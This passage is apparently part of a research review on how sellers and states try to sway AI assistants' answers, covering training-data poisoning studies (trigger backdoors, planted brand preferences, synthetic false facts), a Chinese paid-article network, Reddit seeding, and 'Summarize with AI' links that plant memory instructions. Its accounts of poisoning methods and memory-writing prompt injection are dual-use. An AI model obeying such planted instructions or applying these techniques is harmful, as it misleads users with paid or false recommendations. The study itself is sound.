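The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (an unusual string of characters that makes a model misbehave) and then gibberish. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

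Models of every size learned from 250 planted documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model needed no more planted documents than the smallest, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to attack.

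A seller of liver tablets can't assume that this number applies to their product. A trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts the planted documents, just as nothing competed with the articles on the invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol". An opinion about a real brand has to compete with every other page that mentions the brand, and it has to affect answers to ordinary questions, which don't contain a trigger.

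The planted documents were also much longer than comments, averaging 1,680 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), while a 37-word comment has about 50. So 250 comments would contain about 3% as much planted text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the trigger would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger that made a model switch from English to German weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

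An opinion does have one advantage over a trigger: it looks like ordinary writing. Some developers have an AI model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the claim that one company was better than another survived in 65% of the rewritten pages, compared with about 1% for the kind of gibberish used with triggers.

Model size may also affect triggers and opinions differently. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) planted a triggered behavior that survived post-training and was stronger in larger models. Experiments with brands have had less consistent results.

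### Training a model to prefer one brand

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could learn a preference that needs no trigger. They chose 50 pairs of competitors, such as HP and Epson printers, and picked a favorite from each pair at random. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions and answers that praised the favorite. The researchers put 40 of these in the training data as chats between a user and an assistant, and kept the other 10 for testing. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted text.

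To test a model, the researchers gave it a question and two possible answers, one for each product. They counted the attack as a success if the model assigned a higher probability to the answer that praised the chosen product. Models trained on the planted text consistently favored the chosen products more often than clean models did, even after post-training. The same method worked for false comparisons, such as the claim that Yahoo handles more searches than Google.

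However, the amount of planted text was large, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about two million comments. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with a trigger that made models produce gibberish, and it still worked at 0.001%. Another trigger, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after post-training, so a model can lose some planted behavior before its release.

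Graf and colleagues repeated the experiment with three of the same pairs, planting preferences for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They used smaller models but measured how much of the preference remained after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that trains a model on example questions and answers. The table shows how many percentage points higher the preference for the planted company was than in a clean model of the same size, when planted chats made up 0.1% of the training text.

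| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the largest model, the planted text raised the preference from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning, only 2.6 points of this 19-point increase remained, although the tuning examples contained nothing meant to counter the planted text. Smaller models kept a larger share of the increase.

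Planting less text made little difference. At 0.001%, a hundredth of the amount in the table, the largest model's preference still rose by 11.2 points after pretraining and by 2.3 after instruction tuning. The researchers tested each pair with only 20 questions, so gaps of a point or two between these figures may be noise.

The form of the planted text may matter more. A comment that labels its speakers as "User" and "Assistant" looks odd and is easy to filter out. The researchers also tested the text without labels, which is the version closest to what people post under articles. It worked about as well in pretraining, raising the largest model's preference by 18.2 points, but after instruction tuning the effect was −0.3 points, essentially zero.

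Zhang and colleagues found a lasting bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters and saw no clear pattern by size, which conflicts with the suggestion that planted preferences fade in larger models. Their post-training used different examples, and their planted chats imitated the formats of five existing chatbots. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but nobody has compared the two setups directly.

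Both studies compared the probabilities of prepared answers, so the bias that remained may be too small to change what a model writes. Both also named the two competitors in the question. A shopper who asks for the best liver supplement names none, so a model that has learned that one brand is better than another could still recommend a third.

### Where brand recommendations come from

Parikh's research suggests that planted text influences only part of how models arrive at a recommendation. He asked 102 models about 42 categories of brands. When asked to name a running shoe brand, they usually named Nike, but they usually recommended Brooks when asked for a recommendation. He also asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, and in 26 of the categories the most common pick differed from the brand the models named most often.

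To find out when this difference arises, Parikh examined three series of open models whose developer had released a copy after each stage of training. Some of the difference was already present after pretraining. One model completed a sentence recommending a good web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10. Models evidently learn which brands appear in advice as well as which are famous, so a seller would presumably want planted text to read like advice.

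Preference training, a later stage in which a model learns which of two answers is better, produced a larger shift. It moved the models 11 to 24 points toward the brands that the 102 models tended to pick. Its data hardly mentioned brands. Among 260,000 pairs of answers for one series, Parikh found only three in which the better answer to a request for advice named the brand in question. He suspects that the AI models that judged the answers passed on their own preferences, but he could not establish this.

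An outsider has no obvious way to influence that stage. Planted text might add a brand to the candidates a model considers, while later training helps decide which one it picks. Graf and colleagues' models did not go through preference training, which might have strengthened or weakened the effect they measured. All three of Parikh's model series came from one lab and share much of their training recipe, so other developers' models might develop preferences differently.

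### How deeply false facts take hold

A seller might instead want a model to learn a false fact, such as that a clinical trial found the seller's tablets effective. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied how a model's knowledge changes when it is updated with new text. They further trained finished models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 facts. One false statement was that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck.

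When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. The models tended to keep the correct answer through a long stretch of training and then switch abruptly. If preferences change in the same way, a small pilot campaign with no visible effect would be a poor predictor of a larger one's effect.

These percentages are shares of the additional training text, not of the web. That text contained only statements about the tested facts, so even the 10% condition had a far higher concentration of planted statements than any seller could arrange. The training also made the models' common-sense reasoning much worse, and after long training they produced repetitive fragments when justifying false answers. A developer would probably notice this damage before releasing the update.

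The models' answers shifted more on concrete, common facts than on specialized ones, contrary to the expectation that little-covered subjects are the easiest to manipulate. The test used only 52 facts, each with plenty of planted text, so it doesn't show what would happen with an obscure company about which a model has learned almost nothing.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how firmly a false fact takes hold in a much larger model. They tested 24 false facts, one at a time. For each, they had an AI model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and academic papers, as if the fact were true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3, a finished chatbot with 70 billion parameters, on the result.

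The researchers tested whether the model would apply the false facts as well as repeat them. After it learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, they asked it for recipes and for code to control an oven. The model used most of the false facts in such tasks. It also kept to its answer when told that its training had included something false, and when another AI model argued against it for four turns. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were much less stable. A claim about an unfamiliar supplement is more like the plausible facts, which held up well.

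False facts usually began to take hold at 2,000 to 10,000 documents. It made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. If this also holds in pretraining, a paid article would not need a respected byline to influence a model, though a respected host might still help it get past the filters. When the researchers used more kinds of documents without increasing the total, the model applied the fact more widely. Generating the 40,000 documents for each fact cost $16 to $80, depending on which AI model wrote them.

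These experiments required direct access to the model, and half of the training text concerned a single fact. A seller on the open web would have neither advantage. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a 2025 study of the same technique, notes that using fewer documents or adding unrelated text also affects how well a model learns a false fact. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites several projects that mixed such documents into earlier stages of training to teach models general values. Documents can therefore shape broad attitudes without a trigger, at least when their writers also control the training.

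A model may be harder to talk out of a false fact it learned in training than one it has just read. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned a false fact under pressure if it came only from their instructions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar gap, with models trained on 10,000 documents about the fact resisting more strongly. A customer who questions an assistant's claim about a supplement might therefore get it to reconsider if the claim came from a web page, but not if the assistant learned it in training.

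### Commercial models and evidence of real use

No experiment described here planted a brand preference in the pretraining data of a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Leading commercial models train on far more text and go through much longer post-training, so the effect on them could be weaker or stronger.

The number of posts a seller would need depends largely on whether planting a preference takes a fixed number of texts, as planting a trigger seems to, or a fixed share of the training data. Graf and colleagues' smallest dose, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens for their largest model, or roughly 10,000 comments. If the number matters, a spammer could reach it with about 260,000 posts on pages that accept comments. If the share matters, the same dose for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be two million comments, which would take about 50 million posts. Developers could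 make all of these posts useless by removing comments before training, as Graf and colleagues suggest.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already exploited expired domains. They checked two image collections and found only one domain that fitted the pattern, and its new owner was just showing an advertisement in place of every picture. None of the later experiments documents a company that planted text in training data for profit, although Zhang and colleagues warn that companies have an obvious financial reason to try.

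Such a case would be hard to recognize. A paid listicle that an assistant can fetch today may end up in the training data for next year's models, even if the seller didn't plan it. Developers may already have collected some of what Athenahealth wrote for chatbots, or some of the Chinese network's paid articles. Outsiders usually can't check what a commercial developer collected, or tell whether a model's favorable answers about a brand come from paid articles or from satisfied customers.

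## What AI assistants cite and recommend in practice

An assistant's citations are easier to inspect than its training data, and several groups of researchers studied them on a large scale in 2026. The researchers asked assistants about real products and topics, so their results are closer to what users see than results for invented subjects. However, the researchers cannot determine what an assistant would have answered if a seller had published nothing.

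### Where the cited pages come from

Different search engines' AI summaries can refer to very different sources for the same question. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, put 500 general questions in Chinese to Baidu and Google and recorded the sites shown with each AI summary. Google's summaries referred to 2,843 sites, compared with 443 for Baidu's. The most common site accounted for 6.6% of Google's references and 27.1% of Baidu's. Baidu owns several of the sites its summaries referred to most, including its encyclopedia and Baijiahao, a platform where anyone with an account can publish articles.

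The two engines shared only 103 sites, although their answers were usually similar in meaning by a rough automatic measure. A seller who wants to influence both would probably have to publish in different places for each. A shopper in China may see different sources, because the researchers translated the questions from English, searched from Milan, and asked few questions about shopping.

Sources also differ between versions of the same assistant. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, collected 160,860 citations from the apps and websites of Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen. When they asked Qwen's app and website the same question, the cited pages overlapped by 1.4% on average. For DeepSeek, the overlap was 41%. A screenshot from one version is therefore weak evidence that an agency has influenced the other. (Zhen and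 colleagues work at a research institute of Aidso, whose tool for monitoring AI search collected the data.)

Companies' own websites received 13% of these citations, while news sites, industry portals and social media together received 69%. Among cited pages with a known date, the median age was 18 days for the most time-sensitive questions and 101 days for the least, so a seller who pays for a listicle may have to keep paying for new ones to stay cited.

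Language models wrote many of the pages that AI assistants cite. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classified about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages they tested as AI-written. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

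The true share is probably higher, because Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people but missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. The share of AI-written pages doesn't measure manipulation, since such pages aren't necessarily paid for or false. But it shows that AI assistants cite text that is easy to produce, even when it isn't on a famous site. About 97% of the AI-written pages were outside the 25 most-cited sites, which is some evidence against the prediction that manipulators will concentrate on trusted sites.

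### Tracing a network through its clients' names

An audit of citations cannot tell who paid for a page. Tang and colleagues started from the other end, with the accounts that had published the two articles they ordered. Their software, GEOHunter, relies on the fact that a paid article has to name the client somewhere. It works as follows:

1. Collect the articles of an account known to belong to the network, and have an AI model pick out likely clients from the titles.
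2. Discard famous brands and generic names, which ordinary writers also use.
3. Search each platform for the remaining names and list every account with one of them in a title.
4. Accept an account if it has published since the start of 2025 and shows a sign of coordination, such as copied titles.
5. Search the accepted accounts for more clients, and stop when new searches turn up few new accounts.

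This led to 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, which left the 1,985 accounts behind the 466,357 placements. Tang and colleagues estimate that they found about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts such searches could reach, so the whole network is larger.

The check of 72 accounts supports this selection less strongly than readers might assume from its 92% figures. Sixty-five of the accounts belonged to the network, so a rule that accepted every account would have been right 90% of the time. GEOHunter wrongly accepted five of the seven accounts that did not belong.

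The timing of the articles is better evidence of coordination. For the median lesser-known client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when one account promoted the client, another account did too. If the accounts had chosen their weeks independently, the figure would have been 29.4%. Posting together was one of the signs used to accept accounts, which could have inflated this result. But when the researchers left out accounts accepted for that reason alone, the overlap still exceeded chance for 101 of 174 clients. Some pairs of accounts also copied titles from one platform to another, typically within 32 minutes. One Baijiahao account matched 16 of its 17 titles to those of a Bilibili account that had published one of the ordered articles, usually within a minute.

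Among lesser-known clients with at least 50 placements, the longest campaign typically lasted more than six months. The accounts are more disposable. On Bilibili, 68% of accounts outside the car trade began with a paid article, and many stopped promoting anyone after a season or two.

### How much of the network reaches the answers

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants the kinds of questions that the network's articles answer, such as which brand of liver pills is good. They put nine product and service questions to each assistant, usually three times. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve, and the researchers linked these pages to the network at three levels of strictness:

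- **Strict (4.5% of pages):** one of the network's known accounts published the page.
- **Extended (7.2%):** this adds pages elsewhere whose title matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account.
- **Broad (20%):** this adds every page that names the client, including genuine reviews and news.

The strict figure is close to a minimum, because it misses copies on other sites and accounts that GEOHunter did not find, while the broad figure is more like a maximum. When the researchers removed news outlets and mistaken matches, the lower two figures fell to 3.9% and 5.8%.

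The table also shows how often answers named a client and a leading brand in the same category. Those two columns come from a separate set of 14 questions.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
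| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, is the most exposed, and most of this material reached it through Baijiahao, a platform Baidu also owns. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao. Of the network accounts that had promoted the clients in question, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao but only 4 of 391 on Bilibili. AI-written pages in general come from many obscure sites, but this network seems to benefit a great deal from a host that the search engine favors.

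Only the broad test linked any of ChatGPT's cited pages to the network, and a genuine review would also pass that test. The researchers used old models, versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, through programming interfaces, so the figures may not describe the current ChatGPT and Gemini apps.

### Which clients the answers name

The 14 questions in the second set were about clients with sustained campaigns. Of the 334 usable answers from eight assistants, 52% named the client and 68% named the category leader. With so few questions, the gap could be due to chance.

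How often the answers named the client varied widely by category. They did so at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, but at most 17% of the time in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. Clients who had published more in the previous year were named no more often. The 14 clients were all heavy publishers, which makes them a poor sample for detecting such a relationship, but a separate test of 40 clients with widely varying output also found none.

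Data from Zhen and colleagues seem at first to contradict this. A brand mentioned on only one of the pages cited for an answer was named in that answer 2.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a brand mentioned on at least 11. The pattern held for both rare and common brands in the data.

Both results can be true, because a client can publish many articles without an assistant retrieving many of them for a particular question. A thousand articles on accounts that the search never reaches should have no effect on the answer. Agencies that charge by the article may therefore be selling articles that have little effect on what assistants say.

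A good product also gets repeated mentions, because many reviewers independently recommend it. Zhen and colleagues did not separate independent reviews from copies, so their figures don't show that a seller could get the same result by publishing one claim eleven times. The figures are consistent with the prediction that sellers will fake agreement, but they don't test it.

### Brands that models already favor

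Large brands have an advantage even without planting pages. For *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), Monaco, Lenti and Pierri asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 shopping questions in Italian about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They collected 19,200 answers, half with web search on, and measured each brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google.

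The models named and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Web search did not reduce the advantage of popular brands. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with web search off, and in 0.89 more with it on. Describing the buyer reduced the advantage somewhat, perhaps because a budget or a stage of life rules out some obvious choices. Popular brands may be better, and these results don't separate quality from fame.

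To isolate the effect of a name, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five real product pages for each of 24 questions and changed the names on one page. That page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand and product names than under invented ones. A little-known real brand ranked 0.19 places higher than an invented brand, but a famous brand did not clearly outrank a little-known one when neither had made the product described. When the page text is the same, whether a brand is recognized at all seems to matter more than how famous it is.

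When Monaco and colleagues rewrote companies' own product pages without changing the facts, the products rose only 0.02 places on average. Bagga and colleagues had found gains of almost 0.6 places for rewritten Amazon listings, though in longer lists. Companies' own pages may leave less room for improvement than Amazon listings, and Monaco and colleagues also kept the length nearly constant. A new maker of liver tablets therefore ranks slightly below established makers when the evidence is equal, and it has a reason to buy placements because it cannot count on honest editing to catch up.

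### What the answers repeat

The clearest case of a network's claim appearing in AI answers involves a bicycle brand. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming the brand. Many of the placements described a supposedly traditional hierarchy of bicycle makers, "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Asked to rank road-bike brands, Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Gemini also repeated it and cited one of the network's Bilibili articles.

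Google's AI Overviews cited the same Bilibili article but named an established rival as the king, and said the client's title came from commercial promotion. An assistant can evidently recognize such a claim as promotion, at least sometimes.

The network was less successful at defending clients' reputations. Tang and colleagues asked the assistant whether two clients, a stock-advice firm and a face-mask brand, were reliable. In 18% of the 50 answers, the assistant cited a network article that defended the client. But in 19 of the 25 answers about the stock-advice firm, it mentioned that a regulator had penalized the firm. This is only one firm, but the result is what one would expect where an official record exists.

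The assistants did much worse when asked which GEO agencies are good. Of 25 answers, 21 named an agency that advertises through the network, and one agency appeared in 17. The trade is new, and agencies probably write much of the material about it.

### Why the results do not show cause

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only associations. They had no record of the assistants' answers before the campaigns began, and no comparison with similar brands that had not paid for placements. A company that can afford months of placements probably also advertises elsewhere, sells a lot and gets genuine reviews, any of which could contribute to the association.

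The researchers based their questions on the titles of the network's articles, to test whether assistants would find them. An ordinary shopper might ask about something the network has never covered, so the share of network pages in everyday answers could be lower.

A supporting citation also doesn't show where a recommendation came from. In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. The page may have put the name into the answer, but Chen and Koudas found that models also search for brands they already favor. In the study by Monaco and colleagues, GPT-5.5's first search about travel already contained 45% of the most popular brands it later mentioned, compared with 7% of the least popular. ChatGPT also named the network's clients in 26% of its answers to the first set of questions, even though none of the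 pages it cited met the extended test.

The bicycle case is harder to explain away because the phrase is so unusual. But an article on a car website shares a long passage with a network article, and the researchers could not tell who had copied whom or which page Wenxin had relied on.

To settle the question, an experimenter could randomly choose which of several similar products to promote, and ask the assistants about all of them before and after the promotion. An agency could do this with its own clients, but university researchers would have to plant advertising where real shoppers would find it.

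### How the network reacted to publicity

In December 2025, half of the network's placements on Bilibili had a ranking in the title. That share fell after a national television broadcast exposed a similar service in March 2026, and by September it was 18%. The share of titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%, and other formats also grew. Part of the change came about because different accounts were posting. Among 135 accounts active both before and after the broadcast, the share of ranking titles fell only from 54% to 40%.

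The bicycle campaign published rankings through the summer, then moved away from them within days, around the time Chinese regulators criticized GEO marketing. In early September, 71 of its 80 new placements used other formats. Many warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then described the client's "real" position in the market. Of the 27 accounts that published the new titles, 16 had published rankings for the brand in August.

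This fits the prediction that formats change faster than the coordination behind them. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast either. But clients may have started asking for different articles, and the researchers did not repeat their full test of coordinated timing for the months after March. The main evidence that coordination persisted is therefore the number of accounts and the bicycle campaign.

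### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) described how some companies try to influence assistants one user at a time through the "Summarize with AI" buttons that appear on many web pages. The button opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt prefilled by the link. The prompt asks for a summary of the page but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the reader's click submits the prompt, it appears to be the reader's own request. If the assistant saves the instruction, it could affect later conversations on other subjects, even those in which the assistant never searches the web.

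Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All the companies were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. They worked in finance, health, law and other fields, and one sold security products. Some prompts only asked the assistant to cite the company in future, while others tried to store a whole paragraph of marketing copy. A free software package called CiteMET generates such buttons, so adding one takes almost no technical skill.

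The count covers attempts and doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft reported that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft sells security software that can search for these links, so it benefits if customers worry about them. The count may be too low, though, because Microsoft looked only at links in emails, and most such buttons are presumably on websites.

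Users can remove a planted memory more easily than a preference the model learned in training, because most assistants let people see and delete stored memories. But someone who clicked a button weeks ago has little reason to check them.

### The Pravda network: grooming or data voids?

An assistant may repeat a planted claim because someone has influenced the model, or because it found almost nothing else on the subject. Researchers have argued about which explanation applies to the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in a 2025 audit that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network. This raised fears that Russia was "grooming" language models by publishing huge amounts of text for them to absorb.

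*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), which Tang and colleagues cite, disputes that explanation. It argues that chatbots refer to Kremlin disinformation because of gaps in the available information rather than because of manipulation.

If grooming changed what the models learned, they should repeat the false claims even with web search off and on subjects that reliable outlets cover well. If data voids are the cause, the claims should appear mainly in answers to narrow questions that few other sources address, and become rarer once a reliable page covers them. Counting how often chatbots repeat the network's claims can distinguish between these explanations only if the questions vary in how much reliable coverage they have.

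Even a publisher that deliberately floods the web may succeed only where nobody else has written anything. In that case, publishing a good answer to the neglected question might help more than trying to remove every copy of the false one.

The commercial evidence partly fits the data-void explanation. Assistants readily adopted the invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol", and they usually reported the stock-advice firm's penalty despite the articles defending the firm. The split between product categories is harder to explain. Tang and colleagues found no clear sign that a dominant leader kept clients out of the answers in some categories. They did not measure how much independent material existed on each product, so it is unknown whether the clients that assistants almost always named had simply faced less competition.

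## The market for influence, and the rules against it

Tang and colleagues could read the Chinese network's articles but not its contracts. Most information about what clients pay and what agencies promise them comes from reporters, some of them undercover, and from the agencies' sales pages.

### What the agencies sell

Evan Bailyn, who runs the American agency First Page Sage, explained his method to the Wall Street Journal in January 2026. According to a summary by PPC Land (2026), the agency puts a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients. If enough company blogs call a hot tub "highest-rated for sciatica", ChatGPT may name it first when someone asks for the best hot tub for sciatica. One agency arranged all the statements, but they look like agreement among ten sources, which is the kind of fakery the economics of copying would lead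 one to expect.

Many of Bailyn's clients are fairly obscure makers of specialized products. He has less success where independent coverage exists. One client wanted ChatGPT to say that the company wasn't based in China, but major news outlets had already reported its origins, and Bailyn said his agency couldn't counter that coverage.

Other sellers offer to publish content in bulk. Il Post's *Influenzare le risposte dei chatbot può essere semplice* (2026) quotes one, RedRover, which promises to do this through thousands of social media accounts. Some brands publish the content themselves. Il Post also cites a count by The Atlantic, which found at least 60 rankings of e-commerce platforms on Shopify's website, all with Shopify first. ClickUp, which makes project-management software, had published almost 300 such lists.

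In China, small and new brands often buy GEO because they can't afford advertising on the large platforms, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). Makers of health products and cosmetics, which have high profit margins, often buy it too. One agency places articles on news sites that accept payment, and posts text that those sites would reject through self-publishing accounts. Listed companies are also customers. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes agencies that meet companies before earnings announcements to plan what chatbots will tell investors. The agencies also offer to bury bad news or plant damaging material about competitors.

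Chinese prices range from pocket money to the cost of a modest advertising campaign:

| Service | Price | What the seller offered |
|---|---|---|
| GEO software | 39.9 yuan ($6) | Writes articles and posts them automatically |
| Cheapest agency package | 299 yuan ($44) | Basic promotion |
| Annual agency contract | 6,600 yuan ($970) | A place in the top three |
| Campaign for a listed company | About 50,000 yuan ($7,400) a quarter | 80–90% of investors who ask will see the client's version |

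The last promise comes from an industry executive, and checking it would take hundreds of repeated questions. Agencies usually just ask the assistant about a product category before and after the campaign. If the brand was missing the first time and appears the second, they treat the job as more or less done, but answers vary so much that a brand can appear by luck.

GEO agencies also use GEO to promote themselves. Tang and colleagues found that, since 2025, 264 of the network's accounts have published 2,628 placements whose titles advertise GEO services.

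### The peptide sellers on Reddit

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies market some of them for fitness and long life, often for unapproved uses. The moderators said sellers were using the forum for "AEO", or answer engine optimization, another name for GEO. Koebler (2026) reported the ban in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, for the technology site 404 Media.

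*Brands are spamming Reddit's r/biohackers* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that agencies got brands mentioned in busy discussions by paying real people and using old accounts that seemed human. The posts didn't look like advertisements, so moderators could recognize them only by looking for patterns. The moderators worried about removing genuine users' posts, and about missing a dubious product that then hurt someone.

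Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts* (2026) explains that both subjects can now be discussed only in weekly threads. This probably makes manipulation harder, because a seller can no longer start a discussion under a title that matches a buyer's question. A new thread every week also gives any one page less time to become a regular source for AI systems. But the ban also applies to people who want to warn others about a side effect. If honest users write less about peptides as a result, the moderators may have made the subject more of a data void.

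The moderators could see suspicious posts but not who had paid for them. Their account is good evidence that somebody was flooding the forum, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT's answers changed. The experiments on research agents do suggest how that could happen.

Reddit's rules don't fit the problem very well. An archived copy of its content policy forbids deceptive impersonation of a person or organization, but lets users hide their real names. A marketer who invents a satisfied customer isn't impersonating anyone in particular, so moderators have to rely on rules against spam and their own forum's rules.

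### An invented wristband on national television

China Central Television's annual consumer-rights broadcast, which names companies that mistreat customers, covered GEO on March 15, 2026. An industry insider bought software called Liqing for 39.9 yuan and entered details of an invented wristband, the Apollo-9, with features including "quantum entanglement sensing". The software wrote articles about the wristband and posted them through accounts set up in advance.

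Two hours later, the insider asked a leading Chinese assistant about the Apollo-9 by name. The assistant repeated the invented features and cited one of the articles. After three days and 11 articles, most of them fake expert reviews, two assistants recommended the wristband when asked for a good health wristband, without the Apollo-9 being named. This result is more impressive than the first because the fake articles had to compete with plenty of reviews of real wristbands. But the program set out to expose the trade, and its two successes don't show how often such attempts work.

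One agency that CCTV's reporters contacted claimed more than 200 clients and said it had to keep publishing because the AI systems updated every week. The man behind Liqing said that everyone in GEO was "poisoning", and that merchants also used such tools to smear their competitors.

Assistants later correctly described the Apollo-9 as the fake from the broadcast. News coverage had filled the data void, so they could do this without having become better at detecting lies. The day after the broadcast, a Bilibili user repeated the trick with a different invented product.

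### The Chinese campaign and the first fines

On April 30 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. GMT8 Press published a translation of the notice, *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, which lists "malicious marketing" through GEO as a form of data poisoning, along with forging authoritative data and tampering with training data. The campaign also targets people who sell tools and tutorials for poisoning, and AI services that don't cross-check their sources or link to them. The regulator published bulletins in July and September, and the September bulletin again named malicious GEO marketing.

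Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the trade had never stopped, and that the publicity had made it better known. Agencies that used to offer to influence a model's answers now spoke of "source management" and of helping models understand a brand accurately. The paid network that Tang and colleagues studied also changed its formats but kept publishing.

Chinese authorities have fined at least two agencies, but the fines were small. ITHome's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that Shenzhen's market regulator fined an agency 50,000 yuan for inventing industry ratings and spreading them on several social platforms. The agency had used software to identify the content AI models favored. In June, a Beijing district had fined another agency the same amount for false claims on its own website, including a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. Each fine is about what a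 listed company pays an agency for one quarter. If the chance of being caught is low, a fine of that size is unlikely to deter a busy agency.

The Shenzhen regulator relied on China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which forbids false promotion. The Advertising Law also requires advertising to be recognizable as advertising. Guidance from August 2024 applies this requirement to online content that promotes a product without a label, so an unlabeled placement can be illegal even if every word is true.

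Law professor Zhao Binghao, quoted in Caixin Global, says these laws date from traditional media and leave liability for GEO unsettled. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, think the law is clearer on outright fabrication. A regulator that finds an invented rating doesn't have to prove that an AI system cited it or that a customer believed it. It is also no defense that the product appears in only some answers. The client who ordered the fabrication would usually bear the main responsibility, but an agency that knew about it could also be liable.

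A harder case for regulators is an agency that publishes many articles that are each roughly true but together give a one-sided picture. A regulator would have to show that the whole campaign misleads people. If it also alleged interference with the AI system itself, it would need evidence of how the interference worked, and one wrong answer from the system would not be enough.

Makers of GEO software may have more to fear from private lawsuits. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a Hangzhou court ordered two AI companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan because their service mass-produced fake endorsements. A program like Liqing does much the same thing, though the case wasn't about AI answers. China has also introduced voluntary standards for GEO agencies that cover contracts, pricing, measurement and manipulation, according to *China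 Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026).

### Google's rule on AI answers

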